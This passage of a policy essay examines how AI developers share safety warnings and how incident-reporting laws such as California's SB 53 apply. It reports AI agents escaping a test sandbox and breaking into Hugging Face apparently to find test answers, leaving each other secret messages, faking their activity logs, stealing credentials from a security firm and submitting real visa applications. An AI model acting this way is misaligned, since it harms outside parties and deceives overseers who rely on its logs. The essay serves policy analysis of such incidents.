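In practice, members may read the categories more broadly. For example, the improved safety protocols they have exchanged could include rules for test environments. The Forum's description also doesn't rule out an engineer calling a competitor outside the agreement, although the call might lack the agreement's legal protections. Supplier contracts may be a further obstacle if they require customers to keep product faults confidential.

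Irregular isn't a member, so it couldn't have sent its own warning through the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other AI developers. Suppliers would be at least as useful to include, since they know who has the faulty product. The members could also settle the question of scope by adding shared suppliers and components as a fourth category, which wouldn't require them to tell each other anything about their models.

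### Competition law

Competition law gives companies reason to be careful, mainly because rivals can use a joint project to agree on prices, slow down development or shut someone out of the market. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that their agreement to share pollution-control technology was a way to avoid competing over it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could face a similar accusation if they met to discuss a safety problem and then all delayed their next models.

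Sharing information about model copying is particularly awkward because the companies are cooperating against competitors. According to the April report, the companies were sharing only limited information because they weren't sure what the law allowed. In June, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under competition and export control law.

Sharing a warning about a defect is usually much easier to defend than sharing prices or plans for future products. For example, a company can warn a competitor that a supplier's test network was connected to the internet without revealing either. The legal risk begins if the companies go on to discuss whether they should all stop using the supplier, a decision each can make alone after hearing the facts. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical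 information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange such information for defensive purposes without breaking federal competition law.

These protections were written with hacking in mind. They should cover a flaw in vLLM but may not cover a chip that calculates wrongly or a jailbreak that produces advice about pathogens. The 2015 act has also become unreliable. Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then resorted to short-term fixes, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026). In November 2026, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the act was due to expire again in December.

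The government has weakened a related protection. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed a council where companies that run essential services could discuss threats with officials. Its replacement's charter leaves out the liability protections that had reassured companies about competition law, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

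Companies also have an interest in exaggerating the legal danger, since it gives them a respectable reason to say nothing. Competition authorities could most simply address this by publishing examples of what AI developers may tell each other, including news of a fault at a shared supplier. This wouldn't require a new law, and it would make it harder for companies to use legal risk as an excuse for silence.

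### Companies and researchers outside the agreement

Nvidia, Moonshot AI and xAI don't belong to the Forum, so warnings sent under the agreement don't reach them. Defects in shared software can still affect them or their users. The vLLM flaw described at the start affected users of models from Nvidia and Moonshot AI, and SGLang lists xAI among its users.

The Forum has good reasons to stay small, since a working jailbreak is dangerous in the wrong hands and people speak more freely to colleagues they know. Admitting Moonshot would be especially hard because Anthropic has accused the company of copying Claude. But these reasons apply mainly to sharing instructions for an attack. The Forum could tell outsiders that a particular version of a program is unsafe, or that a testing company's settings need checking, without sharing any jailbreaks.

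Smaller developers are at a further disadvantage if AI companies exchange knowledge as steel companies did. The managers Schrader studied preferred to help people who had useful knowledge of their own. A start-up with a handful of engineers may have little to trade and is also less likely to find a defect without help.

Outside researchers find many of the defects, as Oligo did in the inference servers, but then have to work out which companies to tell and persuade each one to listen. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that researchers describe flaws in a standard format and that a shared system pass each report to every developer and other organisation the flaw might affect. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed agreed rules.

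The proposal suits AI because one jailbreak often works on models from several companies, even if they share no code. A researcher who reported it to only one developer would leave the others exposed, much as Meta's notice about Llama Stack did not help users of vLLM. A central system could also accept reports about shared suppliers, which the Forum's agreement does not clearly cover.

A system for sharing reports of flaws between AI developers would have to avoid becoming a convenient source of attacks. Software makers can usually repair a flaw and publish a new version, whereas a developer may need months to make a model resist a jailbreak, if it succeeds at all. The system could send the full instructions only to affected developers and give everyone else a general description. It also couldn't make anybody respond. SGLang's maintainers didn't reply to CERT/CC, which already passes on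 reports about ordinary software.

### The missing public record

The Forum credits the exchange with improvements but has named none of them and gives no figures. It could argue that members would share less if they expected the details to be published. The calculation about admissions supports that argument, since publicity gives a company more to lose by admitting a problem. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent, how long each took to arrive and how many led to a repair, without naming anyone. Because it has only six members, it might have to publish these figures yearly so that readers couldn't match a warning to a company.

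The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also keeps its reports confidential, but it inspects plants to see whether they have acted on its recommendations. The Forum hasn't described any comparable check. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies plan a standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. If the body gets inspectors, they could check what each developer did with the warnings it received.

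Meserole also asked the government to clarify when it might have to release information that companies give it voluntarily. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute* already offers companies considerable reassurance.

### Centres backed by the US government

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects warnings about security threats and sends them to its members. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for one for AI. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber director, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in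 development, CISA official says* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since.

IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for information technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it should take on the work itself. Meserole likewise told Congress that building on relationships people already trust would be faster and more effective. Both speak for organisations that a new centre might compete with. They are probably right about speed, given how little seems to have come of the plan in sixteen months. But the Forum has only six members, and someone still has to reach the developers and suppliers outside it.

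The government moved faster with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. An executive order required it in June 2026, and the White House announced it on July 14. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that engineers from industry and government would confirm the flaws, decide which were most urgent and help fix them. The White House declined to name the companies taking part.

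Gold Eagle checks reports for duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could help with faults like those in vLLM or Artifactory, whether or not the affected companies belong to the Forum. Mondaq notes that companies still have to consider how it will handle liability and confidentiality. Gold Eagle was built for software flaws, so it would probably not cover a testing company's mistake or a defective chip.

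Geller (2026) reported on November 2, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force, although CISA helps run Gold Eagle and took part in the talks about the AI centre. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the operators of essential services. On November 12, the task force discussed national standards for how AI developers should share cybersecurity information and report safety incidents.

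## Reports to regulators: the AI breaches of 2026

California had a law on reporting AI incidents well before the White House task force took up the subject, and events in the summer of 2026 tested it. During an internal hacking evaluation in July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

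Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also gone to the authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But California officials concluded that the state's AI law had not required OpenAI to report anything.

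### What SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report every "critical safety incident". The statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

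- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

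A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

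A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The reporting section of the statute requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. A developer doesn't have to name the supplier or component involved.

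Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office may learn of some dangers early this way, but only if the developer has looked for them.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The office and the attorney general may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That list doesn't include other developers, and they can't get the reports through a public records request because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The copies that legislators receive may have trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025).

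The office must produce a yearly summary, and the state's list of required reports says the first is due on January 1, 2027. The summary must combine the incidents anonymously and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, so it is unlikely to tell another company which program to repair. It was not meant to do that, since the legislature's stated reason for timely reporting is to let the government monitor risks and respond to them, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

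### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Nobody died or was injured, and no damage near $1 billion is known, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined that clause in July and found each part of it uncertain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts at the time didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

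Investigators to whom OpenAI had given access reported in late August that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly clear case of deceiving its readers. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before that report, so the question should have been reconsidered.

The law excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

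The hardest requirement to meet in arguing that the breach was reportable is that it "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered a break-in with little financial damage and no injuries too remote from mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. They didn't show that such an attack could do damage on the scale the law requires, so the state's answer was defensible but not obvious. Arnold and Llerena make the better criticism that a developer often can't know whether an incident reveals a greater risk until someone has investigated it, and reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

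Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which he told Mission Local he believed would have covered the breach. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own initiative, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have had to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the breach qualified. In July, before the hearing, Wiener had told KQED that he considered SB 53 strong but unfinished.

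### The Irregular incidents under the same definition

The break-ins from Irregular's test environment are an easier case. The clause on weights doesn't apply because nobody stole or changed a model's weights. The break-ins did real harm, but fell far short of a catastrophe. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the package Claude published took login details from a security company's scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. The developers arguably lost control of their models, but this injured no one.

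The remaining possibility is deception, but the models didn't need to deceive anyone to reach the internet because the connection was open. Anthropic has called its models reckless, which is different from being deceptive. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* likewise reports that neither Anthropic's nor Meta's cases triggered the law.

A lower threshold would have helped with Google, the slowest of the four developers. Google heard from Irregular in late July, so a 15-day limit would have required it to report to the state by mid-August, about five weeks before the public learned of the case. A lower threshold would have made little difference to Anthropic, which published within a week of finding its incidents.

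Only Irregular knew which customers were affected, but it would not have had to report to the state under any threshold, because it doesn't train frontier models. The state could have received four reports about one open connection, and none would have had to mention Irregular. The American nuclear industry's rule on defects, 10 CFR Part 21, also had gaps, but it covered suppliers.

### Laws in other places

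The table compares SB 53 with the laws that bear most directly on AI developers and their software.

| Law | Must someone report a defect that hasn't yet caused harm? | Must someone tell other users of the component? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, apart from some cases of deception by a model | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | No |
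| EU AI Act and its code of practice | No, there must be a serious incident | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Only if an attacker is already using it | Yes, the maker must tell affected users |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Yes, if it is a security flaw | Yes, the maker must tell users who may be affected |

*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. All three combine public safety frameworks with incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena found that they define a critical safety incident identically, so a breach that falls below the threshold in California should also fall below it in New York and Illinois. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The New York legislature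 had passed a broader definition in June 2025, much like the one in SB 1047, but the state then adopted California's.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure, to five for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 for some other harms. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

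The EU rules fit the Hugging Face breach better than California's do, because the EU code specifically covers cyberattacks. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU doesn't require an independent investigation afterwards.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Under the act as adopted, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. They must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. Such warnings would have been useful to operators of JFrog's Artifactory, but the reported attacks on its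 August flaw began about ten days before the duty took effect. The act would not have required Ollama's makers to report the flaws in its updater during the ninety days they left them unrepaired, unless someone had been exploiting them.

From December 2027, the act will also require a maker that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source component, to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Under this rule, a company that found the unsafe code in vLLM would have had to tell vLLM's maintainers, but SGLang's maintainers would not have heard about it unless somebody noticed that SGLang had copied the same file.

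China's rules go furthest. Since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, even if nobody has exploited them. They must also fix the flaw, inform users who may be affected, and tell the maker of any component that contains it. The rules forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had told the makers of Log4j, a widely used program, about a severe flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

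Of the rules in the table, only China's and the Cyber Resilience Act require a company to warn other users, and both apply to security flaws in products. The Google compiler routine that returned wrong results wasn't a security flaw, and neither is a chip that miscalculates. Irregular's open connection was a security problem, but it was in a service, not a product Irregular sold, so it probably falls outside both.

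### Reports that no law required

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and correcting safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines.

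Since then, the administration has asked for more than it can legally demand. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model told to fill in a practice copy of a government form had failed to load it and found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic had already reported this to the government. The White House task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and soon afterwards asked a senior defence official to design a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). But the task force isn't a regulator, and the practices that three federal agencies published the next day are voluntary.

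The public may not see much of what companies report. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's plan for overseeing advanced models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach was one such incident.

A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why the starting point of a reporting deadline matters. The access took place in June 2026, OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government was not informed until September 10. California's SB 53 sets a limit of 15 days from discovery. Under that limit, OpenAI would have been late only if it became aware of the access before August 26. The weeks before it became aware would not have counted, and a reporting deadline does not make a company discover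 an incident sooner. SB 53 also does not require a Californian company to tell a foreign government about an incident.

Enforcement agencies have used more general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta called the breach "entirely foreseeable", accused the company of misleading the public, and complained that it had not given detailed information about dozens of other incidents. The case might make internal documents public, as the lawsuit over the Paris crash did with Applegate's memorandum, but that could take years. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The agency doesn't appear to have announced any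 findings.

### The case for wider duties

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report anything likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would include model theft and loss of control even where nobody was harmed. Because one software flaw may affect many companies, they also want governments to be able to warn those that are vulnerable, which SB 53 does not provide for.

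Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that voluntarily comes forward gets more scrutiny than one that stays silent. OpenAI published an account of its breach and now faces a lawsuit over it. If every company has to report, being open is less of a disadvantage.

A legal duty to report helps more when concealment is likely to be caught. In the earlier example of two companies with a safety fix, each was $250,000 better off keeping quiet about the defect. If the law required a report and the authority passed the warning on to the other company, a company would do better by reporting when the expected penalty for silence was more than $250,000. SB 53 allows a maximum of $1 million per violation, so the state would have to catch more than one concealed case in four. That looks optimistic, given that two of the three organisations Claude broke into hadn't noticed. Lawmakers could raise the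 penalty, but they could also require developers to search their logs, which would make it harder to miss an incident or to claim to have missed it.

Voluntary investigations also have limits. OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to look into the company's safeguards or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. Other developers would most want to know about those two subjects.

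Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more patient in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They see SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government the means to check them. They agree that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they consider how officials sort the incident reports one of the main decisions still to be made. Several contributors have since changed jobs. One is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which will sort the reports, and others are at Anthropic and OpenAI.

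Some researchers would extend incident reporting beyond the largest developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, reports about models below its size limit.

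### The case against

The Frontier Model Forum raises the most practical objection, that trivial reports would bury the serious ones. Anthropic's second search of its logs flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found four serious incidents, and the American car regulator missed an exploding airbag among far fewer reports. This is a good reason to define incidents carefully, but not to wait for deaths. A duty to report only confirmed break-ins into outside systems would have produced perhaps a few dozen reports in 2026.

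Such a definition is hard to draft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, as safety research in other industries does, but found no agreed definition for AI as of July 2025. A definition that included near misses would still leave out a hidden defect like the one in Google's compiler.

Collecting reports about unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because a government database of them is an obvious target for spies and the government that keeps it may be tempted to use the flaws itself. Microsoft warned in 2022 that China's rules might let parts of the Chinese government stockpile flaws for attacks. Dozens of security specialists made a similar objection to the Cyber Resilience Act in a 2023 open letter, because makers have to report within 24 hours, usually before they have a repair. This concern is serious for software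 like Artifactory, but much less so for a miscalculating chip or a testing company's open connection, which the company can close the same day. For ordinary software flaws, the authority could first accept a notice without technical details and ask for the details once a fix is out.

Companies may also become less candid or search less thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search for them. If every discovery led to a report, an investigation and possibly a lawsuit, a more cautious company might not search. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies gain by doing fewer or weaker ones. They suggest minimum requirements, clear confidentiality rules, and letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. Anonymous reports would protect the companies,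 but officials trying to trace a shared supplier would need at least the supplier's name.

Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that developers can't manage AI's risks alone and shouldn't be expected to, and that the industries using AI matter just as much. She offers this as an argument against concentrating regulation on developers, but it is also a reason to involve suppliers.

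### Proposed changes to SB 53

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and most of what happened at Irregular, but it might not cover the visa applications, since the model filled in a public form. The proposal was also fairly easy for OpenAI to make because it had already disclosed its own case.

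On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, which the governor's office released on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. They would also cut the 15-day limit to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw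 Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Under a 48-hour limit, California would have learned about the open connection before Irregular, the company that could close it. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by Friday, July 24, so its report would have been due on Sunday, the day before it told Irregular. The governor's summary of the recommendations mentions no duty on suppliers or duty to warn them. Legislators could add both without much difficulty by requiring a developer to notify the supplier when it notifies the state, and requiring the supplier to notify its other customers. Congress did something similar for cars in the TREAD Act, which made manufacturers report foreign repairs that the regulator would otherwise have missed.
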